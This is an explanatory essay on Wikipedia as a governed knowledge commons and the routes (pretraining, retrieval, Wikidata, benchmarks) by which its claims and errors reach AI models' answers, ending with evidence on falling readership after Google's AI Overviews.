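# Governing the knowledge commons that AI models depend on for truthful answers

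## What the knowledge commons is, who maintains it, and what a truthful answer requires

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers have been writing since 2001. It has more than 300 language editions, each with its own community and rules, and the English edition alone has over 7 million articles. The Citizens and Technology Lab's *Discovering our Collective Potential with the Science of Wikipedia* (2026) reports that economists value the English edition at roughly $42 billion a year to the United States in consumer surplus, which is the value users get beyond what they pay. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn facts from Wikipedia's text and look facts up in it, and developers use it to grade the models' answers. An error in one article can therefore reach many people who never open the article.

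Wikipedia is the best-known example of a knowledge commons, a body of knowledge that many people build and maintain together and that anyone may use. In *Knowledge commons*, Madison, Strandburg and Frischmann (2019) use the term in a stricter sense, for a community's way of governing how its members share a resource and, in some cases, create it. The distinction matters because a copy of the text doesn't include the people who correct it. Anyone can download the whole text of Wikipedia, but the download starts to go out of date at once.

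Wikipedia's text is available under the CC BY-SA 4.0 licence (Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike), which lets anyone copy, alter and sell it if they give credit and indicate their changes. Anyone who publishes an altered version must use the same licence.

### Why some shared resources last

The theory of the commons began in 1968, when the biologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture on which each herder gains the full value of an extra animal while all the herders share the damage it does. Every herder keeps adding animals, and the pasture fails. Hardin saw no remedy except private ownership or government control. But his pasture was "open to all", as Hess and Ostrom (2003) pointed out in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, and many jointly owned pastures limit who can use them.

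The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected case studies of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users governed, some for centuries, and won a Nobel prize in 2009 for this work. She first looked for specific rules that the successful systems shared, but could not find any. They did share more general features, which she published in 1990 as eight design principles. She later reviewed these principles in a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), edited by Ingram and Hong.

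Ostrom's explanation rests on conditional cooperation. Many people will follow a rule that requires some sacrifice as long as they believe most others are following it too, and they stop when they begin to feel like suckers. Clear boundaries help because they establish who belongs to the group and whose conduct matters. Monitors, who are users themselves or answer to the users, assure people that others are following the rules. Penalties start very low, which puzzled Ostrom because in the economics of crime a penalty has to outweigh the gain from the offence. She came to see the first penalty as information. It shows the offender and everyone else that somebody noticed, while an honest mistake is punished only lightly.

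The remaining principles keep the rules fair and up to date. Those who take more from the resource contribute more labour or money, and most people bound by the rules can help change them. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply in a local forum. The government leaves users free to organise, and large systems consist of small groups nested inside bigger ones.

Michael Cox, then a graduate student, coded 33 papers in which other scholars had applied the principles to their own cases. Twenty-four supported the principles moderately or strongly, four were neutral, four were moderately negative and one was strongly negative. That is a good record for a social theory, but the cases came from forests, pastures, irrigation and fishing, so they aren't direct evidence about an encyclopedia.

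Unlike grass on a shared pasture, an idea is not used up when someone uses it, as Hess and Ostrom (2005) explain in *A Framework for Analyzing the Knowledge Commons*. But the labour and computing power needed to maintain a digital commons are scarce, according to Linåker and Runeson (2022) in *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common*. They argue that a natural commons has to restrain use, whereas a digital one has to encourage both use and contribution, within the limits of what its maintainers can handle. At Wikipedia, the important boundary is therefore who may contribute, and on what terms.

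A plausible but unsourced article uses up editors' time, much as an extra cow uses up shared pasture. An editor might spend an hour checking an article that someone may have spent a minute on. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Korean Wikipedia ran short of reviewing time after one of its editors built a translation tool on a language model. Users began producing translations faster than the community could review them, so it organised extra reviewing and eventually capped the tool's use.

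Some of Ostrom's principles fit Wikipedia badly. Nearly all readers use it without contributing, as the project's founders intended, so benefits are far from proportional to contributions. A French essay, *Un avenir commun au sein de la société numérique* (2025), applies the principles to Wikipedia one at a time, notes that there are sometimes too few moderators, and concludes that the equivalence with a natural commons does not really work. The Community Data Science Collective's *On The Challenges of Governing the Online Commons* makes the related objection that applying the principles directly would miss the power differences and adversarial incentives in online communities. Both objections seem right. The principles are still a good checklist (who may contribute, who is watching, what happens to rule-breakers, who can change the rules), but they are not a basis for predicting that a website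 with all eight will survive.

### Who does what at Wikipedia

Editors write the articles. Nobody assigns them work, and most need no permission to begin. Roughly 40,000 people make at least five edits a month on English Wikipedia, and within such a community a small core does a disproportionate share of both the writing and the maintenance. Much of the work is invisible to readers. Editors patrol new pages, undo bad changes, tag articles for cleanup and argue about all these tasks on discussion pages. This indirect work took up a rising share of their effort as Wikipedia grew.

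They have help from bots, which are programs that editors write and run to undo obvious vandalism and keep templates and categories in order. Song and colleagues cite research in which damaging edits stayed up far longer while anti-vandalism bots were offline.

Administrators are editors to whom the community has given extra tools for deleting pages, locking them against editing and blocking accounts. The P2P Foundation's *Wikipedia* page adds that they close certain discussions and decide the outcome, and can see most deleted material. They have no special say over what is true. On the English edition, disputes that other methods have failed to settle go to the Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected editors that rules mainly on conduct and does not decide the content of articles.

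Each language edition chooses its own administrators and writes its own rules. German Wikipedia hides a newcomer's edit from ordinary readers until an experienced editor has looked at it, while English Wikipedia does this only on selected pages. Authority is also dispersed within an edition. *Decentralization in Wikipedia Governance* (2009), based on interviews with 20 people who had held various responsibilities on the English edition, describes highly refined policies and governance that was becoming more decentralised as the community grew.

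Two kinds of organisation support the editors. National chapters, such as Wikimedia Korea or Wikimedia CH in Switzerland, are separate associations that support volunteers in their own countries and speak for the projects there. The Wikimedia Foundation, a US nonprofit, runs the servers, develops the software, defends the projects in court and raises most of the money, but it does not write the articles. The Korean translation tool involved all of these groups. A volunteer developed it, the national chapter supported the work, the Foundation's cloud service hosts it, and the editors of Korean Wikipedia decided how much anyone could use it.

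Wikipedia's money and new volunteers both come from its readers. In *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026) describe a cycle in which editors write articles, search engines show them, readers arrive, and a few of those readers become editors or donate after seeing a fundraising banner. Wikimedia CH commissioned the paper, which argues for a particular strategy, and Tarkowski and Valdelli concede that nobody has tried to measure the cycle's value precisely. The mechanism itself is hardly disputed, and it makes Wikipedia vulnerable to anything that answers readers' questions before they reach the site.

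Other commons matter to AI models too, and they have different owners:

- Wikidata is a database of facts in a form that programs can read ("Paris", "capital of", "France"), which volunteers edit. The Wikimedia Foundation hosts it and the German chapter, Wikimedia Deutschland, develops much of its software, largely on donations.
- Stack Overflow is a site where programmers answer one another's questions for free. A company runs it, which the investment group Prosus bought in 2021, and its income comes from business customers, advertising and the licensing of data.
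- OpenStreetMap is a map of the world that volunteers draw and correct. The OpenStreetMap Foundation, a small UK nonprofit, runs the core servers on donations and membership fees, some of them from companies that use the map.
- The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library in San Francisco, keeps old copies of web pages, including many that Wikipedia cites and that have since vanished. Donations, grants and fees for services to libraries pay for it.
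- Common Crawl is a US nonprofit that copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away in bulk, and many developers take training text from it. Its founder, Gil Elbaz, paid for most of its early years, and AI companies have donated since.

Common Crawl is a commons only in the sense that anyone may use it. No community corrects the pages it collects, so its copies keep any false claims the pages contained when they were crawled.

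### How a claim gets in, and how it comes out

Three policies govern the content of English Wikipedia, and the other large editions have close equivalents. Verifiability means readers must be able to find each claim in a published, reliable source. The ban on original research excludes anything that no such source contains, including a conclusion an editor reaches by combining two sources when neither contains it. "Neutral point of view" means an article describes the significant views in reliable sources fairly and roughly in proportion to their prominence there. Editors settled these norms early in the project's history and have changed them little since.

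Suppose an editor adds to a chemist's Wikipedia biography that she was born in 1871. On most editions, the sentence goes live immediately. A bot may check the edit within seconds, but it may miss a wrong year because the error does not look like vandalism. Editors who watch the article see the change, and the page's public history keeps both versions and records which account made the edit. Anyone who doubts the date can add a "citation needed" tag, as Wikipedia's "Citation needed" information page explains, or remove the sentence.

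Wikipedia's verifiability policy places the burden of proof on whoever wants to include a sentence. That person must cite a reliable source that directly supports any quotation, and any claim that another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge. Editors should immediately remove contentious claims about living people if they are poorly sourced. If two editors still disagree, they discuss the dispute on the article's talk page, then before a wider audience on a noticeboard. An administrator may lock the page in the meantime. The aim is to reach consensus rather than to count votes.

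Two things about this procedure matter for AI. It starts only when somebody doubts the claim, so 1871 can stand for years on a page that nobody watches. It also tests whether a source supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. The policy used to state the threshold for inclusion as "verifiability, not truth". *Verifiability, and truth*, an opinion essay by Wikipedia contributors, explains that editors could not add views merely because they believed them correct, and argues that content must also fit the known facts.

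The novelist Philip Roth ran into Wikipedia's sourcing rule when he asked the site to correct its description of the origin of his novel *The Human Stain*. As Postrel recounts in *Who Killed Wikipedia*, an administrator agreed that an author is the greatest authority on their own work, but replied that "we require secondary sources". Roth then published the correction as an open letter in *The New Yorker* in 2012, which gave editors something to cite. Volunteers who cannot verify who is writing to them, and who mostly are not experts, have few better options, even if the result looks absurd. But the rule also means that Wikipedia inherits the gaps in what has been published. Tarkowski and Valdelli note that sources from richer countries were easier to find and cite from the start, and the rule favoured them.

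### How accurate the result is

The best-known test dates from December 2005, when the journal *Nature* asked experts to review entries on 42 scientific topics from Wikipedia and *Encyclopædia Britannica* without knowing which was which. They found 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia, about four per article, and 123 in Britannica, about three per article. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors. Britannica called the study "fatally flawed", saying that *Nature* had used excerpts, stitched some texts together and not checked its reviewers' assertions. *Nature* admitted that some texts were compilations but stood by the result.

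Other comparisons from those years had similar results. In 2006 the historian Roy Rosenzweig checked 25 Wikipedia biographies of Americans and judged them surprisingly accurate on names, dates and events, though he found their writers poor at telling important details from trivial ones. In 2007 the German computing magazine *c't* examined 56 entries closely and found no more errors in Wikipedia than in its commercial competitors.

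These samples are small and mostly cover established subjects in English and German, and Wikipedia has been rewritten many times since they were taken. They make it reasonable to think that Wikipedia's better articles were about as reliable as the professional reference works of the day, which had three faults per article. They do not give an error rate for Wikipedia as a whole, and they provide almost no evidence about the smaller language editions.

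Quality also varies widely within a single edition. Editors usually catch crude vandalism quickly, but some fabrications have lasted for years. Most editors are male and white, which skews what Wikipedia covers. Amy Bruckman, a professor who studies online communities, has called Wikipedia as a whole perhaps the most accurate form of information humans have created, but described some of its short articles as "total garbage". A model that agrees with Wikipedia is probably right about the boiling point of ethanol, but agreement is much weaker evidence when the source is an obscure biography with one footnote.

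### Truthful, honest and faithful

What, then, should we call a model that repeats the wrong year from the chemist's biography? Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, offer definitions that keep the possibilities apart. For any statement S:

- a system is *truthful* if, whenever it states S, S is true;
- it is *honest* if, whenever it states S, it believes S;
- it is *undeluded* if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

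"Belief" here means whatever the system represents as true, in a sense that helps predict its behaviour when it acts competently. It need not imply an inner life. In practice, truthfulness and delusion come in degrees, since nobody makes many statements without ever being wrong. If a system states only what it believes, and believes only what is true, it states only what is true, so honesty makes a model truthful only if its beliefs are sound.

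A fourth property, faithfulness, matters for any model that looks things up. An answer is faithful to a source if the source contains what the answer attributes to it. Suppose the chemist was born in 1817 but the article gives 1871. A model that reads the article, takes it as correct and answers "1871" is faithful and honest but not truthful. If the model represents 1817 as the right year but answers "1871" because it was instructed to follow the article, it is faithful and undeluded, but neither honest nor truthful. If it answers "1817" and cites the article, the year is true but the citation is wrong, and a reader who checks it will be confused. "Wikipedia gives 1871" is true because it is a statement about Wikipedia, but a reader who wanted the birth year still comes away with the wrong one.

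Evans and colleagues would hold AI systems to truthfulness first, partly because it is hard to establish what a system believes. They also worry that if training rewards both honesty and some convenient falsehood, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. Perfect truthfulness is impossible, so they propose that systems avoid *negligent* falsehoods, meaning statements that a system of its time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. They add that a system must also be informative, because one that believed nothing and stated nothing would count as truthful, honest and undeluded.

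Evans and colleagues think that a falsehood that comes from a misleading source is probably not negligent and should not be sanctioned. This is fair to the developer if the article was the system's only source. It is less clearly fair if three other accessible sources gave 1817, since negligence on their account depends on what information the system could use. If the article is the only source, somebody has to correct it, because training the model to be more honest will not change the answer.

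## Tracing how a reference work reaches a model's answer

Suppose an editor finds a reliable biography of the chemist and changes her birth year in the Wikipedia article from 1871 to 1817. Readers see the correct year immediately, but people who ask a chatbot may keep getting 1871 for years. This is because the article can reach the chatbot's answer by four routes, each using a separate copy of the birth year.

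The model may have learned the year in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict very large amounts of text. It may also look the year up when someone asks (retrieval), or take it from a database such as Wikidata. The remaining route is evaluation, in which developers compare versions of a model on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with an answer key. That key may come from Wikipedia too.

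| Route | Rough delay before a correction takes effect | Who controls the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Months to years; a model already in use keeps the error | The developer, who picks the copy of Wikipedia and the date of the next training run |
| Retrieval | Minutes to weeks | The company that keeps the search index |
| Structured data | None in Wikidata once someone edits it there, then until each user of the data refreshes its copy | Wikidata's editors, then the companies that copy from it |
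| Evaluation | Until someone issues a new answer key, which may be never | The benchmark's makers and the developers who keep using it |

### Learning the year in pretraining

The Wikimedia Foundation regularly publishes dumps, complete copies of each wiki's text. A developer downloads one, removes redirects, administrative pages and formatting, and splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The developer then mixes the articles with web pages, books, code and scientific papers. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token better. After training on enough sentences that give a chemist's birth year as 1871, the model completes "she was born in" with 1871. It stores no link from the year to the article, so an editor has no entry in the model to correct.

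Dumps can become training text quickly. *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026), an April paper on the South Slavic languages, used dumps dated April 1. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an open training set from June, used dumps from March. But developers also reuse old copies. *Dolma* (2024), the training set of the Allen Institute for AI, a US nonprofit, took its Wikipedia text from dumps of March 2023. The institute released its Olmo 3 models in late 2025. The Wikipedia portion of their training data is labeled "dolma1_7_wiki_en", according to *SwaFlow* (2026), which trained new models on the same data. If the label refers to Dolma's copy of Wikipedia, as it appears to, that text was more than two and a half years old when Olmo 3 came out.

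Further training on recent data does not fully make up for pretraining on old text. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained four models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then trained each model further on a specific task and tested it on data from different years. Even when the further training used data from the same period as the test data, scores fell by about 0.4 points on average for each year between the pretraining text and the test data. The tasks were classifying and summarising news, tweets and scientific papers, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about birth dates.

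### How much of the training mix is Wikipedia

The simplest estimate of dependence is a count of how often a model reads a source:

times read = (share of the mix × total training tokens) ÷ tokens in the source

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports how often OpenAI used each source when it trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. Filtered web text contained 410 billion tokens and made up 60% of the training mix, so OpenAI used it only 0.44 times on average. Wikipedia contained 3 billion tokens and made up about 3% of the mix, so it was used 3.4 times. OpenAI deliberately trained GPT-3 on a passage of Wikipedia nearly eight times as often as a passage of web text because it considered Wikipedia better text.

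That mix is now out of date, and other models of the period differed widely. Longpre and colleagues list Wikipedia shares ranging from 76% for Google's BERT, which trained only on Wikipedia and books, to less than 1% for Google's T5. They also complain that many leading developers did not document how they chose their data. The evidence on recent mixes comes from open models, whose developers publish the training data.

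In Olmo 3's mix, *SwaFlow* counted 2.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia out of about 6.4 trillion, or 0.04%, while web pages made up 76%. Wikipedia no longer gets extra weight either, since a training run of 2 trillion tokens would cover 30% of its text and 32% of the web text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes pretraining as about one pass through the mix, so the model was trained on each article roughly once. A further stage of 100 billion tokens combined the best of the pretraining data with practice material, including general-knowledge questions, which may have repeated some of Wikipedia's facts. Olmo 3's predecessor, OLMo 2, was also trained on Wikipedia, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports 1 to 1.5 training passes through its whole mix, depending on the model's size.

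Wikipedia's share can be much larger in a small research mix. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) used a mix of 60 billion tokens, with 6.0% from Wikipedia and another 7.4% from a related set named Wikiref. Wikipedia's 6.0% is 150 times its share in Olmo 3's mix, although the amount of Wikipedia text is about the same (3.6 billion tokens against 2.7 billion). All these English mixes contain around 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, so its share has fallen mostly because the rest of the mix has grown.

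This is also why the popular figure of 3 to 5% for Wikipedia's share of training data is a poor guide. El Louadi (2025), in *Can we cite Wikipedia?*, repeats it for ChatGPT from a 2023 magazine article. It fits the GPT-3 generation, but OpenAI has not published the training mixes of its current models. A regulator could ask for each source's size, number of passes, resulting token count and share in each training phase, as *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports for its three phases. The regulator should also ask for the date of the Wikipedia dump.

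Even full disclosure would not reveal all of Wikipedia's influence. Web text includes pages that copy its articles or repeat its facts. Developers have also used Wikipedia to choose which web pages to keep. As Longpre and colleagues describe, OpenAI and Google trained the filters for GPT-3 and PaLM to recognise good text using examples that included Wikipedia, while Meta's examples for LLaMA were pages that Wikipedia cites.

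### What happens when researchers change the data

Removing a source and retraining the model gives more direct evidence than counting tokens. Longpre and colleagues did this with the Pile, an open collection of 22 sources that they sorted into nine groups. They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on the whole collection, then nine more that each lacked one group, and tested them all on 27 sets of questions.

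Removing Wikipedia, which made up about 2% of the data, lowered scores by 1.3 on questions drawn from Wikipedia and by 0.3 on average. Removing Common Crawl, the bulk web text that made up 27% of the data, lowered them by 3.2 and 4.8 respectively. Wikipedia text therefore helped roughly five times as much as the same amount of web text on questions about Wikipedia's own content, but removing the web text lowered scores more overall.

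I would not lean on that factor of five.

Scores on one group of tests rose by 7.2 when Wikipedia was missing, for no obvious reason, which suggests the results are quite noisy. Many of the tests also supply a passage, so they do not measure what a model remembers. The other sources still contained copies of Wikipedia's facts, so the experiment shows what happens when a developer leaves out one file, which is a much smaller change than losing Wikipedia altogether.

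Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided the problem of hidden copies by generating biographies of people who do not exist, each with six attributes such as a birth date and an employer. They calculated that models stored about 2 bits of this information per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures.

Allen-Zhu and Li then added junk data, so that only one eighth of the training tokens came from the useful biographies. The rest described 100 million other invented people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the useful knowledge that the model stored fell by a factor of 20 compared with the same number of exposures and no junk. Compared with that baseline, the loss was a factor of 3 with 300 exposures and 1.3 with 1,000. The junk did no harm when it was highly repetitive.

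Putting a special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The training data did not explain what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to writing "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph and expect real domain names to work the same way. However, their token separated useful text from junk perfectly, and no web address does that.

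The size of the effect on a real mix is hard to predict. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) found that, in models of up to a billion parameters, learning from a small, knowledge-rich source can change abruptly as its share of the mix changes. Results at a share of 2% may therefore be of little use for predicting the effect at 0.04%.

Later experiments put real source labels on real web text:

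- Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, placed the domain name before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. A model of 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens then matched the average score of an ordinary one trained on 240 billion (56.7, against 55.7 for an ordinary model trained on 160 billion). They ran each experiment once. Scrambled addresses also worked, so the benefit seems to come from grouping documents by source.
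- Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, did not reproduce that result with the same method. When they used full web addresses throughout training, their model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary one trained on 100 billion, but only when the test prompt included five worked examples. Without examples there was no clear gain.
- Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, found that detailed quality scores sped up training about as much as addresses did, while coarse scores did not help. Using both labels together added nothing by the end.
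- *MAPLE* (2026) tested labels on news text and found a modest but consistent benefit.

Labels probably help, but by much less than the synthetic experiment suggests. None of these studies tested whether the models repeated fewer false statements. A label that helps a model learn from Wikipedia should also help it learn an error, such as the 1871 date, if the article contained it.

### Looking the year up

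In retrieval, the system turns the user's question into a search and adds passages from a few of the resulting pages to the model's input. The model then writes an answer from them, often with links. Retrieval can make up for gaps in what the model learned in training. The GPT-3 paper compares the two approaches on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. GPT-3, given some examples but without looking anything up, answered 29.9% correctly. RAG, a far smaller system that looked up passages in Wikipedia, answered 44.5% correctly. On a separate set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored slightly higher than RAG.

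The corrected year becomes available as soon as the search index has a new copy of the article. El Louadi repeats a report that new Wikipedia articles appear in Google about 15 minutes after approval. An edit to an obscure biography may wait longer for a crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically. The editor has no control over which pages the system picks. It may choose a genealogy site that copied the old date, 1871, years ago, or answer from its training data without searching.

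Citation counts give a rough idea of how much AI search depends on Wikipedia. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that Google's AI summaries cited Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit most often. Together, the three sites made up 15% of the sources in the summaries, compared with 17% in ordinary search results. Wikipedia alone must have made up less than 15% of the summaries' sources.

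Marketing firms have published more dramatic numbers, partly because of the denominators they chose. Profound, a firm that helps brands appear in AI answers, reported in 2025 that Wikipedia received 47.9% of ChatGPT's citations to the ten sites it cited most, but 7.8% of ChatGPT's citations overall. El Louadi cites such firms for the claim that Wikipedia is the most cited source in AI answers, and notes that the AI search service Perplexity relied more on Reddit. These measurements are well over a year old, and the services have changed since.

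A citation also doesn't prove that the answer depended on the cited page. The model may have generated the answer without the source and added the link afterwards, or it may have used Wikipedia's text through another site. A better test would be to give the model the same questions with Wikipedia in the index and again with Wikipedia and its copies removed, then count how many answers change.

### Taking the year from a database

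Wikidata stores the birth year as a separate entry: the chemist, "date of birth", 1871. Search engines have used facts in this form for years. Tarkowski and Valdelli date the practice to 2012, when Google launched its Knowledge Graph and began to show Wikipedia content directly in search results. An AI system can query such a database and put the result in its answer.

Correcting the Wikipedia article does not correct Wikidata, which needs a separate edit that is easy to forget. A bot may have copied 1871 from Wikipedia to Wikidata, in which case the two agree but are not independent sources. But a single edit to Wikidata reaches every language edition that displays its dates and every service that queries it live. Companies that keep their own copy of Wikidata get the edit only when they choose to refresh it.

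Databases remain useful because models cannot easily memorise everything in them. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a well-trained model of 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. But Wikidata is much larger, and obscure facts rarely appear in training data often enough for a model to learn them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

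### Marking the wrong year as correct

A benchmark affects the answer only indirectly, by giving higher scores to models that answer 1871. Olmo 3's developers, for example, chose between training mixes using a set of benchmarks that included Natural Questions, SQuAD and DROP, which all use Wikipedia passages. One wrong year would hardly affect such a choice, but a consistent bias toward Wikipedia's claims could.

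Three well-known tests of factual accuracy got their answers in different ways:

- TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Its makers wrote the true and false answers themselves and gave a supporting source for each question, such as a Wikipedia page.
- FActScore, by Min and colleagues (2023), splits a model's biography of a person into short claims and calculates the share that a reference source supports. For the main tests, that source was Wikipedia.
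- SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short questions. One person wrote each question and answer, a second answered independently, and OpenAI kept the question only if they agreed. Answers needed support from two different websites, and Wikipedia was one of them for most questions.

FActScore would count "born in 1817" as unsupported as long as its copy of Wikipedia gave 1871. SimpleQA's second website offers some protection, unless that site copied the year from Wikipedia. TruthfulQA would probably never include a question about the chemist, since few people hold any belief about her.

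If a fraction *e* of the answer key is false, a model that is always right scores 1 − *e*, while a model that reproduces the key scores 100%. Nobody can detect this from the scores alone, because the benchmark has no other record of the truth. A model's score can differ from its real accuracy by as much as *e*, so when two models score less than 2*e* apart, the less accurate one may have the higher score. OpenAI estimated SimpleQA's error rate at about 3% after a third person answered a sample of the questions. That check would catch careless mistakes, but it would miss an error that all three people found on the same page. Estimating *e* properly requires checking a sample of answers against sources that do not derive from Wikipedia.

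Correcting the article can make a good model look worse, because a model that looks up the new date, 1817, is marked wrong if the test's answer key still has the old one. Longpre and colleagues found a related effect in training, where models trained on newer text did worse on older tests, so benchmarks go out of date as well as models. GPT-3's developers had a different problem with four Wikipedia-based tests of text prediction, which they dropped because the training data contained all of the test text.

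### Whether the dependence is shrinking

Wikipedia arguably matters less than it did. Its share of Olmo 3's training mix is tiny, while scientific papers and other PDFs make up nearly 14%. A system with a search tool can open the chemist's obituary instead of an encyclopedia's summary of it. Developers can also generate as much synthetic data (training text written by a model) as they like.

Synthetic data is the weakest part of that case, because its facts still have to come from a source. The French company Pleias, which builds training sets from open data, generated its SYNTH dataset (2025) from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles. If one of those articles contains a wrong year, a program may turn it into dozens of exercises that repeat the error. Such repetition adds up quickly. When Allen-Zhu and Li had a model write each invented biography 40 times, 25 passes through the data gave 1,000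 exposures to every fact. A training mix can therefore contain almost no text labeled "Wikipedia" and still teach Wikipedia's facts thoroughly. Model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on other models' output, is a separate danger.

Primary sources offer more independence where they exist online and a system can find and interpret them. They make the most difference in science. Wikipedia was never essential for famous facts. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass through Common Crawl might present the capital of the United States a million times. The chemist's birth year, however, might appear on only three pages, two of them copied from the third.

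Tracing methods could eventually show which answers rest on only a few pages. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey, divides them into methods that work backwards from a finished model and methods that mark the training text in advance. It is hard to tell the page that supports an answer from pages that merely resemble it. *DataDignity* (2026) tests this with 3,537 invented articles in Wikipedia's style, for which the true source of an answer is known, whereas in real training data it is uncertain.

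Tarkowski and Valdelli point out that small Wikipedias are often the only structured sources in their languages, which makes them key resources for AI developers. Developers could probably replace much of what Wikipedia supplies on well-documented subjects in English, but an article about an obscure person, or in a language with little else online, may be nearly all the material available. These articles also have the fewest editors watching them.

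## Measuring the loss of readers and editors

If no editor is watching the chemist's article, the wrong birth year stays there until a reader notices it and clicks "edit". Someone who sees "1871" in an AI summary at the top of Google's results can't edit it there. This is why many people worry that AI users will keep relying on Wikipedia's facts but stop visiting the site, leaving it short of editors to correct them.

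Checking this takes three steps, each with weaker evidence than the last: counting human readers, working out how much of any decline AI caused, and finding out whether editors leave when readers do.

### Counting readers when bots pose as people

Most readers never log in, so the Wikimedia Foundation counts page views rather than people. The Pew Research Center puts human views of Wikipedia over the past decade at 1.9 trillion, or about 508 million a day, roughly half of them on the English edition. Bots now make about 35% of page views, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*. Some imitate a person using a browser, which makes their views hard to exclude from the count.

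An apparent jump in readers from Brazil in May 2025 turned out to be bots of this kind, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. The Foundation improved its detection and, according to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*, reclassified the traffic from March to August 2025. After the recount, readership that had seemed to be holding up was about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024.

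The Foundation seems to have applied the new rules only to 2025. If 2% of the readers it counted as human in 2024 were also disguised bots, the real fall was closer to 6%. Bots that still escape detection make the fall look smaller than it is, because they inflate recent readership.

The decline has since steepened. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that human views fell by 8% in 2025 and by an average of 11.7% in the first five months of 2026. May 2026 had 12.4 billion views, the lowest monthly total since the Foundation began collecting this data in 2015. That is 400 million a day, about a fifth below the ten-year average. The 2026 figure is probably more reliable than the first recount, because most of the months on both sides of the comparison come after the change in bot detection.

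Other measures give quite different results. *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026) cites estimates by the analytics firm Similarweb that visits to Wikipedia fell 22%, from 165 million a day in March 2022 to 128 million in March 2025. But its table of the Wikimedia Foundation's statistics shows page views falling by only about 3% between 2022 and 2025. One visit can include several page views, and the Foundation's total also covers its other projects. Undetected bots may also account for some of the gap. Anyone who quotes a percentage for Wikipedia's lost traffic should therefore give the unit and the dates.

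### What AI Overviews did to English Wikipedia

Since 2024, Google has placed AI Overviews, short answers that a language model writes from web pages, above the links on many results pages. Publishers complain that the overviews take their visitors. Google replies that the overviews make search more useful and that their links send people to good pages.

In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) used the country-by-country release of Google's AI Overviews as a natural experiment. Google began testing the feature on some American searches on 22 March 2024 and gave it to all US users on 15 May. It reached India, Japan, Indonesia and Brazil only on 15 August. For almost five months, many readers of English Wikipedia could see AI Overviews while most readers of the Hindi, Japanese, Indonesian and Portuguese editions could not.

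The sample has 52,262 English articles, each with a version in at least one of the other four languages, which makes 161,382 article-language pairs. Every article had been among an edition's 1,000 most viewed on at least one day before the launch. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared daily views in the 146 days before 22 March with the 146 days from that date. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the unaffected editions from the change in the English one:

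| Average daily views per article | Before | After | Change | Change in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458.4 | 1,216.2 | −242.3 | −16.6% |
| Four comparison languages, pooled | 153.4 | 132.7 | −20.8 | −13.5% |
| English minus comparison | | | −221.5 | |

The paper's headline result is a loss of 221 views, which is 15% of the English starting figure. The full model, which also accounts for each article's usual popularity and for daily events, gives almost the same number. Over the whole sample, the loss comes to 11.5 million views a day.

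However, the 15% estimate assumes that, without AI Overviews, an English article with 1,458 daily views would have lost the same number of views, 21, as a version in another language with 153. That is doubtful, because readership usually rises and falls in proportion to its size. The later period ran into the northern summer, and articles chosen because they were once popular tend to become less so. If such ordinary causes had cut English views by 13.5%, as they did in the other languages, the average would have dropped to about 1,261. It actually dropped to 1,216, only about 3.5% lower.

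Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's own checks support the same conclusion. A multiplicative model, which assumes that causes change views by a percentage, estimates a fall of 3.5%, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly 1% to 6%. A model using the logarithm of views estimates 8.1%, but this may exaggerate the fall because the model gives more weight to articles with a large English audience before the launch, including some that had just had a burst of attention.

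They prefer the absolute figure because a publisher's income depends on the number of views. They also cite research showing that log models can get even the direction of an effect wrong when the two groups differ greatly in size. That is a fair objection to the log model, but the same research recommends a multiplicative model instead, which allows for a percentage decline that all the languages share. Their data therefore support 3.5% much better than 15%.

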